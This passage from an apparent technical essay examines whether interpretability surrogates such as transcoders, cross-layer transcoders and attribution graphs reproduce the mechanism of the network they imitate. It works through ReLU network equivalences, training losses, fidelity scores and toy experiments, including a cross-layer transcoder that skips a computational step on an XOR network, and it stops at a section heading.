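The deep network (left) has two hidden layers with one unit each, and the shallow network (right) has one hidden layer with two units. Both compute the clipped ReLU. At x = 3, the deep network's first unit is off and its second unit outputs 1. In the shallow network, both units are on, with values 3 and 2, and the output is their difference, 1.

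Zhang and Bölcskei also found a complete set of rules for turning ReLU networks into others with the same function. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is x + y, capped at 1. If two networks meet a mild non-degeneracy condition, they agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the logic's axioms can turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. The standard axioms are enough for whole-number weights, but fractional and arbitrary real weights need additional ones.

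One of these axioms, written with ReLUs, becomes

y + ReLU(x − y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

Both sides equal the larger of x and y. Putting −x in place of y gives the two one-unit networks for the absolute value.

This is a kind of identifiability theorem, since it compares networks of any depth and width. But the permitted changes can add or remove a layer or replace a unit with several others, as well as reorder and rescale units, so the function determines the network only up to changes that alter the steps of its computation.

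### How much depth can vary

A network can find the largest of eight numbers by comparing them in pairs. The first hidden layer finds the larger number in each pair, the second does the same with the four that remain, and the third compares the last two. Each intermediate value has an obvious meaning, such as "the largest of the first four numbers".

Two hidden layers are also enough. Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, found exact networks of this depth for the maximum of up to 12 numbers. Their first layer computes maxima of pairs. The second compares sums of these, in terms such as

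max{max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₄), max(x₁, x₅) + max(x₂, x₆)}

and the output is a weighted sum of many such terms, arranged so that everything except the maximum cancels.

They proved equality for all inputs by checking only inputs in increasing order, which is enough because reordering the inputs changes neither the maximum nor the weighted sum. In that order, the larger of any pair is the later one, so each maximum in the first layer is just one of the inputs. This leaves a finite system of linear equations for the weights, which they solved by computer using exact fractions.

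Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different networks of the same general form for five to eight numbers. For eight numbers, Wang and Basu's terms add up four pairwise maxima on each side, while those of Rueß and colleagues add up three. At least three different ReLU networks therefore compute the maximum of eight numbers exactly, and only the tournament has a stage that computes the maximum of each half.

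These results apply to more than maxima, because every continuous piecewise linear function is a sum of maxima of affine functions, with plus or minus signs. Rueß and colleagues conclude that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute any such function of up to 11 inputs exactly, if the layers can be as wide as necessary. For any ReLU network with 11 inputs and fifty hidden layers, there is therefore one with two hidden layers that computes the same function. For a thousand inputs, their upper bound is five hidden layers. They conjecture that two are always enough, and Wang and Basu reported in August 2026 that no function was known to need more.

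### What the function reveals about depth

Depth is still relevant to the function. Grillo and Montúfar prove that some deep ReLU networks compute functions that no shallower generic network (one without exceptional coincidences among its weights) can compute, however wide it is. Every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer contains such deep networks, and they keep this property after any sufficiently small change to their weights.

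The proof uses the bends that show which of two neurons is in the later layer. Grillo and Montúfar construct a network with L hidden layers that has a chain of L creases, each bending at the next. Any generic network with the same function must have the same chain, and each crease in the chain must come from a different hidden layer, so the network has at least L hidden layers.

One example is a function of two inputs computed by a network with three hidden layers. By the result of Rueß and colleagues, some network with two hidden layers also computes it, but no generic one does. The two-layer network's weights must therefore satisfy an exact coincidence, for example one that makes creases cancel each other. Almost any small change to those weights would destroy the coincidence, and the two networks would no longer compute the same function.

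A network's function therefore carries some information about its architecture. If we know that a surrogate is a generic layered ReLU network and that it exactly matches one of these deep networks, we can conclude that it has at least as many layers, but this doesn't determine its widths. The conclusion also requires an exact match, since a shallower generic network might come very close.

A network's function can also reveal its activation function. A tanh network with a linear output computes a smooth, bounded function, while a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear one. Only constant functions are all three, so no ReLU network of any size can exactly copy such a tanh network unless its output is constant.

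### A recurrent network and a chain

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks with different kinds of wiring. Units in both are either on or off and make random errors. Here, "the same function" means that any given input leads to the same output probabilities in both networks.

In the recurrent network, each of four units receives the states of the other three. At every update, a unit switches on if an odd number of the others were on, and it follows this rule correctly 78 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the unit. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two updates later. By then, the input has passed through each of the other three units and returned to unit 1. The starting state of each other unit has also reached unit 1 twice, and the two contributions cancel because adding the same state twice cannot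 change whether a total is odd or even.

The other network is a chain. Each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7 per cent of the time. The input again enters at unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 3 two updates later. The output equals the input if both copies are correct or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303², or about 57.8 per cent. He and colleagues chose the error rates so that the recurrent network's output equals its input with exactly the same probability from all 16 starting states.

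They describe the difference in organisation using *integrated information*, a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness. It roughly measures how much of a system's influence on itself is lost when its connections are cut where the cut does the least damage. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has 0. Nothing feeds into the chain's first unit, so cutting the connections into that unit changes nothing.

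The match holds only at a delay of two updates. After one update, the output probabilities of the recurrent network's unit 1 and the chain's unit 2 differ by as much as 0.477. After three updates, the largest difference between the recurrent network's unit 1 and the chain's unit 4 is 0.074. An observer who can choose the delay can therefore tell the networks apart from outside. At a delay of two, outputs alone can't distinguish the networks after any number of trials, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

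He and colleagues also prove that for any network of this kind and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network with the same output probabilities. They build it by making one copy of all the units for each moment in time, so four units and two updates require 12 units. The feed-forward network differs from the recurrent one in architecture and wiring, and its integrated information is 0. But unlike the chain, it goes through the same intermediate states as the recurrent network, one layer per update.

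### Equal everywhere, equal on the data, nearly equal

The ReLU identities above hold for every real number x. Exact agreement on a finite dataset is much easier to achieve. Consider what happens when we add three units to the absolute-value network:

|x| + ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2)

The extra units cancel everywhere except between 1 and 2, where they add a small triangular bump. The new network agrees with the old one at every whole number, so no dataset of whole numbers, however large, would reveal the difference. At x = 1.5, the new network outputs 2 and the old one outputs 1.5. Removing inputs from a comparison never reduces the number of networks that pass it, and usually increases it.

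Two models can also be approximately equal, with a small error at every input in some region. This neither implies nor follows from exact agreement on a dataset, since it allows small errors at the data points, and models that agree exactly on the data can differ by any amount elsewhere. The surrogates that researchers fit to language models usually agree with them only approximately and only on a finite dataset, so they can have small errors on the data and errors of any size elsewhere.

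Approximate copies are easy to obtain in principle. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved a *universal approximation* theorem for networks with one hidden layer. If the activation function is continuous, bounded and not constant, then for any continuous function, any closed and bounded region of inputs and any error tolerance above zero, some such network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region.

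ReLU is not bounded, but Hornik notes that the result still holds when a combination of units gives a bounded, non-constant function. The clipped ReLU, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is such a combination. So although no ReLU network exactly matches a non-constant tanh network, ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate it to within a millionth, or a billionth, on any bounded region.

Two models can therefore have closely matching outputs even if their architectures differ, including when both belong to an identifiable family. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that the tanh networks in Fefferman's theorem are universal approximators, so a ten-layer tanh network can have close imitators in the same family with far fewer layers. For smooth activation functions, Hornik extends universal approximation to derivatives, which means an imitator can also respond to small input changes in nearly the same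 way as the original.

However, universal approximation is a limited argument against surrogates. The theorem does not specify how many units are needed, and a given surrogate may have too few for the required accuracy. Hornik proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The theorem also does not apply outside the chosen region, and it does not establish whether a surrogate uses the same steps as the original.

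Even a surrogate with the right architecture can mislead if its function only nearly matches the original's. He and colleagues fitted networks to simulated data from other networks of the same type. With 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) observed transitions, the fitted networks' predictions were almost perfect, with an error of at most 0.00004 nats (a unit of information). Yet in 1 per cent of the fits, the integrated information was wrong by more than 20 per cent. Integrated information jumps at certain values of the weights, so two networks on either side of a jump can behave almost identically but differ greatly in integrated information.

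### What follows for a surrogate

The absolute value example disproves the general claim that any two networks with the same function use the same steps, whatever their architectures. To guarantee that a surrogate uses the same steps as the original, one therefore needs to add assumptions about both models and check that both satisfy them.

But the counterexamples do not prove that any particular surrogate differs internally from its original. For example, an MLP layer might have 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a transcoder might have 1,000 ReLU features with exactly the same incoming and outgoing weights, plus 9,000 that never become active. The two would have the same function despite their different architectures, and every active feature would correspond to a neuron. The networks x + 2·ReLU(−x) and −x + 2·ReLU(x) also have the same function, but their units are active on opposite inputs. If we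 know only that a surrogate has the same function as its original, we cannot tell which of these cases it resembles.

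## How transcoders and circuit graphs are fitted, and what their scores measure

The usual training methods for transcoders reward only accurate outputs and a small number of active features. Training could in principle determine which case a surrogate resembles if it also rewarded features that correspond to something in the original model.

### The transcoder and its loss

For an MLP layer's input h, the transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained compute

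z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

T(h) = W_dec·z + b_dec

The list z holds the features' activities. Row i of W_enc is feature i's read direction, and column i of W_dec is its write direction. This is the classic MLP formula with many more units.

To find the weights, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, and minimise the average of

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

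The first term is the squared distance between the true output and the transcoder's output. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the features' total activity. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

If λ were zero, a transcoder could reach a loss of zero by copying the neurons of a ReLU layer. When λ is positive, another solution can have a lower loss than the copy. Suppose two neurons write in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both have activity 1 on some input. Copying them incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that writes in the direction (0.71, 0.71) with activity 1.41 gives the same output, (1, 1), with a penalty of 1.41λ. If the two neurons also fire separately on other inputs, the original layer has no special step for the combination, but the transcoder may well have a feature for it.

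The original weights affect this loss only through the MLP's output, MLP(h). Suppose we fitted one transcoder to ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and another to x + 2·ReLU(−x), using the same inputs and random seed. Both networks compute the absolute value of x, so training would produce the same transcoder both times. At x = 3, the first network uses a ReLU unit and the second uses only its skip path, so the transcoder can be faithful to at most one of them, and we couldn't determine which from the loss.

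### Skip transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a skip path to the transcoder:

S(h) = W₂·TopK(W₁h + b₁) + W_skip·h + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, with k between 32 and 128 in the experiments. Since k fixes the sparsity, the loss is only the squared error.

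The skip path makes the transcoder more accurate. While the same neurons stay active, a ReLU layer is a linear function of its input, and if many are active, its output can vary in many directions. The output of a transcoder with 32 active features can vary in only 32 directions, and the skip path adds some of the missing directions. In the small language model Pythia-160M, patching in a transcoder with 32,768 features and k = 32 raised the next-token loss by 1.23 per cent without a skip path and by 0.73 per cent with one.

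But the skip path also reintroduces the ambiguity of the absolute-value networks, where a skip path can carry any multiple s of x and two ReLU units supply the rest of the output. At most one of these units is active at a time, so a skip transcoder with two features and k = 1 can implement this solution for any s. The squared error is zero for every s, so minimizing the loss does not determine its value.

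In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues, the features at layer ℓ read the residual stream h_ℓ, and the predicted output of each MLP layer adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·h_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ)·a₁ + D(2→ℓ)·a₂ + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a_ℓ

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU with a threshold, E_ℓ holds the read directions, and D(1→ℓ) holds the directions in which layer-1 features write to layer ℓ. For the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, which has 17 MLP layers, a CLT has 153 matrices of write directions, while a set of ordinary transcoders has 17. If all the matrices that connect different layers are zero, the CLT becomes a set of ordinary transcoders, which *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes as a special case of the CLT.

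The CLT's loss adds up the squared errors ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² over all layers, where y_ℓ is the true MLP output. It then adds a penalty of

λ·tanh(c·‖d‖·a)

for each feature, where a is the feature's activity, ‖d‖ is the combined length of its write directions and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to their total activity. Including ‖d‖ closes a loophole: otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving a feature's activity and doubling its write directions, which leaves the output unchanged.

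The three surrogates therefore differ from the original MLP layer in several ways:

| | Original MLP layer | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | typically thousands of neurons | usually far more features than the residual stream has entries | 32,768 to 131,072 features in the tests by Paulo and colleagues | 300,000 to 10 million features over all layers of the 18-layer model |
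| Activation function | ReLU in the classic form, often gated today | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity | not required | penalty on total activity | at most k active features | penalty close to a count of active features |
| Extra paths | none | none | linear path from input to output | from each feature to all later MLP layers |

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

In a full replacement model, each transcoder's errors change the inputs of the next layers, so errors can accumulate. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*:

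1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which specify how much information each head moves between each pair of tokens. They also record the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide.
2. They freeze these values, so that the local model uses them instead of computing its own.
3. At every layer and token, they subtract the CLT's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, the *error term*.

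For example, suppose an MLP layer's true output is (3, 1) and the transcoder's output is (2.5, 1.2). The error term is (0.5, −0.2), and

(2.5, 1.2) + (0.5, −0.2) = (3, 1)

If the transcoder's output had been (−40, 7), the error term would have been (43, −6) and the sum would still have been (3, 1). The local model therefore matches the original exactly on this prompt, even if the transcoder's weights are random. Because the error term guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

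The error term stays fixed when an earlier feature changes. Suppose such a change moves the true output to (1, 2) but the transcoder's output to (2, 1). The local model adds the old error to the transcoder's output and gives (2.5, 0.8). Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away.

With attention and normalisation frozen, active features affect one another's inputs linearly, and this is what makes the graph possible. The edge from feature s to feature t is

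(activity of s) × (effect of one unit of s on the input to t)

Researchers compute the effect by following the write directions of s through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to the read direction of t. If s has activity 4 and an effect of 0.5, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If an error term contributes another 1 and nothing else reaches t, the total input to t is 3. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph does not explain what produces them. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth.

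Because attention is frozen, the graph also does not explain the attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not show why attention picked out that word, presumably because it also followed "Aunt".

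### What each score measures

*Normalised reconstruction error*, also called the variance unexplained, is the squared difference between a transcoder's output and the MLP layer's, as a share of the variation in the MLP layer's outputs. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5 per cent for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and 21.7 per cent for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235.

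A small reconstruction error can still make a model's predictions much worse if it affects something that later layers depend on. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies transcoders that imitate the changes fine-tuning made to a model's MLP layers. After the researchers dropped one term from the training loss, the error in the internal states stayed low, but the model's predictions became much less accurate when transcoders replaced only some of the layers.

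Other scores compare the models' final predictions. The *loss increase* is the rise in next-token loss after the replacement. It compares both models with the actual text, so a surrogate that does better on some tokens and worse on others can have a small loss increase while disagreeing with the original on many tokens. *KL divergence* compares the two models' probabilities directly and is zero only if they are equal. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of cases in which both models give the highest probability to the same token.

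Top-token agreement and KL divergence can give conflicting results. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the surrogate gives them 90 and 10. The top token is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.31 nats. If the original gives 51 and 49 per cent and the surrogate 49 and 51, the top tokens differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

An attribution graph's *completeness score* is the share of its nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. Its *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from features and 20 per cent from errors, and each of those features gets 80 per cent of its input from tokens and 20 per cent from errors. The completeness score is then 0.8, and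 the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Some of these scores compare the surrogate's outputs with the original's, and the graph scores measure how much of the surrogate's own computation runs through its features. None of them compares the steps the surrogate takes with the original's. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

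Scores for the features themselves can also be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input. On several evaluations, autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

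### Why 50 per cent and 98.7 per cent are not comparable

The 50 per cent is the top-1 agreement that Ameisen and colleagues found between the 18-layer transformer and its full replacement model. The replacement model used their largest CLT, had no error terms and computed its own attention. The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. To exclude easy tokens, they kept only cases in which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

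Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7 per cent for Qwen-3 0.6B, using a separate transcoder at each layer. This corresponds to 148 matches out of 150, and the average KL divergence was 0.0004. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding how to update a stored memory, and answering a question from memory. They compared one token per prompt, the one just after a fixed opening. In the updating task, the instructions allow only four answers: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.

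Mao and colleagues do not specify whether error terms were active in this test. With error terms and frozen attention, the agreement would be complete apart from rounding. They also use the score to argue that their failure to find circuits for extracting or answering in this model was not due to poor transcoders. But a replacement model can produce accurate outputs even if its features divide up those computations in a way that hides the circuits.

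Agreement can depend heavily on which tokens are tested. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* compares a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters to the base model from which it was fine-tuned. On 5 million tokens, their top predictions agree 61 per cent of the time, although nobody trained the base model to imitate the reasoning model. Many tokens are easy to predict. A surrogate with 61 per cent agreement on that text would be no better than the base model, but 50 per cent on the harder tokens that Ameisen and colleagues chose could be a good result.

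How closely the surrogate matches the original also depends on how much of the model is replaced. In a vision transformer, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports accuracy close to the original's when transcoders replace only the late layers, but lower accuracy when they replace every layer for all parts of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports replacing all 32 MLP layers in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. The images kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. A single score would not distinguish what was preserved from what changed.

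Even the same transcoders can have very different scores on the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model whose next-token loss was 2.71. They trained the transcoders on the model's final predictions instead of each layer's output. In one version, every transcoder read the original model's residual stream ("clean inputs"). In the other, it read a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders ("inputs with errors"). The loss increases for per-layer transcoders were:

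| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |

If each transcoder had closely copied its MLP layer, the two tests would have given similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on inputs with errors had learned to compensate for errors introduced earlier in the surrogate. The original model doesn't have these errors, so nothing in it corresponds to this compensation.

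Barez and colleagues recommend remeasuring a CLT's fidelity on the particular model and task before relying on its circuits. They note that most published fidelity scores come from small models and short texts similar to the training data.

### Matching the original layer by layer

Olah's argument for optimism is that a surrogate matching the original model layer by layer has little room to diverge from it. This argument applies to transcoders trained on each layer's output, because each transcoder has only a single layer of nonlinear units to get from one state of the residual stream to the next.

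If every transcoder in a replacement model is exact, the residual stream matches the original's after every layer. If the original adds the information that Copenhagen is in Denmark at layer 10, the surrogate cannot add it at layer 3. The two models can differ in mechanism only in how they compute each state from the previous one. This is a much stronger constraint than matching the final output, which can leave even the number of layers undetermined, as with the networks that compute the maximum of eight numbers.

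In practice, transcoders are not exact, which weakens the constraint, especially on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software in a prompt written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Even perfect matching does not determine how the computation is divided up inside a layer. The networks for the absolute value all compute the same function with different units, and the pair r and q can replace the always-on neurons p and q without changing the layer's output. This is a serious problem for attribution graphs, because their nodes are individual features.

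A CLT leaves a further question open: which layer did the work. Consider an original model with one neuron in each of two layers:

u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(u − 1)

A CLT with ReLU features could compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) at layer 1, then write ReLU(x) to layer 1's output and ReLU(x − 1) to layer 2's. Since ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) equals ReLU(x − 1) for every x, the CLT matches the original model's output exactly at both layers. At x = 3, for example, u is 3 and v is 2 in both models. But v depends on u in the original, while the CLT computes both directly from x, so its graph has no edge between them.

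The sparsity penalty sometimes even favours the version with fewer steps. If a later layer only repeats or amplifies what an earlier one wrote, one feature that writes to both layers incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. Ameisen and colleagues note that such amplification is common, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer and older information would otherwise fade in comparison. In the earlier Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then kept reinforcing each other. The CLT's graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful there.

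Skipping steps does not lower the replacement score and may raise it. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT and the per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Paths in the Copenhagen graphs averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If paths here are about as long and lose the same share of influence to errors at each step, the replacement scores should be 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual scores. This rough calculation suggests that much of the CLT's advantage could come from skipping steps, whether or not the original model skips them too.

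## Controlled experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the steps inside a large language model in enough detail to check whether a CLT's graph leaves any out. For a small network with hand-set weights, the formulas give every step. Researchers have trained surrogates on such networks and compared the surrogates' features with the networks' neurons. Sometimes the features matched the neurons almost exactly. In other cases the surrogates produced the right outputs by different steps, largely because of the sparsity penalty.

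### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's toy network takes a list of numbers xᵢ and outputs the absolute value of each. It has two neurons for each number, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), so no neuron combines different numbers. In the training inputs, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder with the tanh sparsity penalty on this network, and the transcoder's features matched the network's neurons with only a small residual.

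He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder now had a feature of the form

p · ReLU(k(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

where k and b are constants. This feature becomes active on p and writes p. The features for positive values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ had also changed, so that they stayed off at p. The original network treats p as three unrelated numbers, so nothing in it corresponds to the new feature.

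Olah gives two necessary conditions for such a "datapoint feature" to form when the original network has not memorised the input. The input must recur in the transcoder's training data, and training must penalise activity. When he varied how often the input recurred and how strong the penalty was, the product of the two determined whether the feature appeared.

A short calculation suggests why the product of sparsity pressure and repetition matters. On p, a copy of the original neurons has three active features, each with activity 1 and a write direction of length 1. The datapoint feature replaces these with a single feature of activity 1 and write length √3. Under the sparsity penalty λ·tanh(c·‖d‖·a) with c = 1, the total penalty is 3·tanh(1)·λ ≈ 2.28λ for the three features and tanh(√3)·λ ≈ 0.94λ for the single one. The datapoint feature therefore lowers the penalty by about 1.35λ whenever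 p occurs. If p makes up a share r of the data, the average reduction is about 1.35·λ·r.

This saving comes with a loss of accuracy on other inputs. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃) instead of ReLU(x₁) is inactive at p and gives the right answer when x₁ is the only nonzero number. But when x₂ is −1 and the other numbers are zero, it outputs ½ instead of 0. At 5 per cent repetition, the saving was just large enough for the datapoint feature to form.

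As Olah notes, language models probably memorise some passages, and a feature specific to one of those passages is correct. But if a transcoder has a feature that responds only to one software licence, we cannot tell from its response alone whether the feature exists because the model treats that licence specially or only because the licence was common in the transcoder's training data.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

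Olah's proposed remedy uses the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives that shows how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For a ReLU layer, we can compute it at a given input by multiplying each active neuron's outgoing weights by its incoming weights and adding up the resulting matrices. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change the sum, so the Jacobian reflects the weights without depending on these trivial symmetries. Olah therefore considers it a natural way to compare mechanisms.

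At p, the two toy models have very different Jacobians. In the original, raising x₁ raises only the first output, so the 3×3 block for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the datapoint feature is p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). It gives the correct output at p, but raising x₁ raises all three outputs, so all nine entries in the block are ones.

*Jacobian matching* adds the squared differences between the entries to the training loss:

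‖J_MLP(x) − J_T(x)‖²

In this example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. A gentler slope for the datapoint feature would reduce it, but never below 2, because a single active feature can only produce a matrix whose rows are multiples of one another, and the original's rows are not. When Shabalin and Piotrowski assess real transcoders, they account for this limit by computing the best match that any transcoder with the same number of active features could achieve.

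A full Jacobian for a layer of a large model has millions of entries, so Olah multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and penalises the squared difference between the results. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. In the example, v = (1, 1, 1) gives a penalty of 12 and v = (1, 1, −1) gives 4. The average over all eight choices of signs is 6, as before.

With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

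Olah presents these results as preliminary and describes two difficulties. One is that training can lower the Jacobian penalty with features that are steep but barely active. For example, 0.01·ReLU(100x − 99.99) adds only 0.0001 to the output at x = 1 but adds 1 to the slope there. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps considerably with this problem.

The other difficulty arises when a model spreads each concept over several neurons. If a concept uses ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for other things those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would also have to reproduce the small components, so he does not expect a perfect match to be desirable.

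There is also a limit that no adjustment of the penalty can remove. Suppose two models f and g have the same outputs throughout some region that has room around each of its points (an *open set*). Choose a point x in the region, a direction v and a step size t small enough that x + tv is still inside. Then

(f(x + tv) − f(x)) / t = (g(x + tv) − g(x)) / t

because the two models agree at both points. As t shrinks, the two sides become the slopes of f and g in the direction v. The Jacobians are therefore equal wherever they exist, and the penalty is zero, however differently the models compute their outputs. For the absolute value at x = −3, the network x + 2·ReLU(−x) has slope 1 − 2 = −1, and −x + 2·ReLU(x) has slope −1 + 0 = −1.

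Jacobian matching nevertheless worked in the toy model because the surrogate computed a different function from the original. At p, both models output 1, 1, 1 for the first three numbers. When x₁ is lowered to 0.9, the original outputs 0.9, 1, 1, while the datapoint feature above produces 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Comparing slopes at p takes little compute and serves as a comparison of outputs at nearby inputs. The added penalty is therefore a stricter test of functional agreement, and it can rule out mechanisms that fail it.

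When several mechanisms compute exactly the same function, the surrogate's architecture and sparsity penalty determine which one training favours. Olah's original network was a good match for both because it is a ReLU layer without a skip path, like the transcoder, and at most one of its neurons is active for each number.

### A surrogate that skips a step

A CLT can also differ from the original in the number of steps, since its early features can write directly to later layers. Georg Lange and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They built a network that computes

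(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of two statements is true. Each of the four inputs is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The neuron e is 1 when a is true and b is false, and f is 1 when b is true and a is false. Both are 0 when a and b are equal, so e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true. Likewise, g + h is 1 exactly when c XOR d is true. The neuron i is therefore 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they do not interfere with one another.

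Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it used only eight first-layer features, as a kind of lookup table, and no second-layer features. Four of the eight responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. Each of the other four responded when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

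Ordinary per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the second step. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and became active only when the answer was true. The architecture did not force this, since the residual stream still contained a, b, c and d and the features could have computed the answer directly from them.

Changing an intermediate value shows that the CLT's account is wrong. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If we set e to 0 between the layers, i drops to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The CLT still predicts 1, because its prediction depends only on a, b, c and d.

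### A one-layer version by hand

We can build such a shortcut without any training. Consider the sum

ReLU(s(a − b) + t(c − d) − 3)

over the four ways of choosing s and t as 1 or −1. On the 16 inputs, a − b is 2 or −2 when a XOR b is true and 0 when it is false, and likewise for c − d. This leaves three cases:

| True XORs | Number of inputs | Largest value of s(a − b) + t(c − d) | Sum of the four ReLUs | Original neuron i |
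|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both XORs are true, only one choice of signs gives 4, so a single ReLU is active. The sum agrees with i on every training input.

The one-layer version can differ from the original on other inputs. If a = 2, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, then a − b = 3 and c − d = 0.5. In the original, e is 2 and the other first-layer neurons are off, so i is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. In the one-layer version, the only active term is ReLU(3 + 0.5 − 3) = 0.5.

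Better weights would not fix this for all real inputs. In the original, i switches on at a − b = 2 as long as c − d is between −1 and 1. When both differences are above 1, it switches on along the line (a − b) + (c − d) = 3, so the boundary bends. A single layer of ReLU or JumpReLU features has only straight boundaries, and the slope changes by the same amount all along each one. So no CLT that uses only first-layer features can match this network everywhere, however many features it has.

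This differs from the pair u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(u − 1), where a CLT can skip the second step and still be exact for every x. Testing outputs on unusual inputs can therefore reveal some shortcuts, but no output test can reveal a shortcut that is exact for every input.

### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

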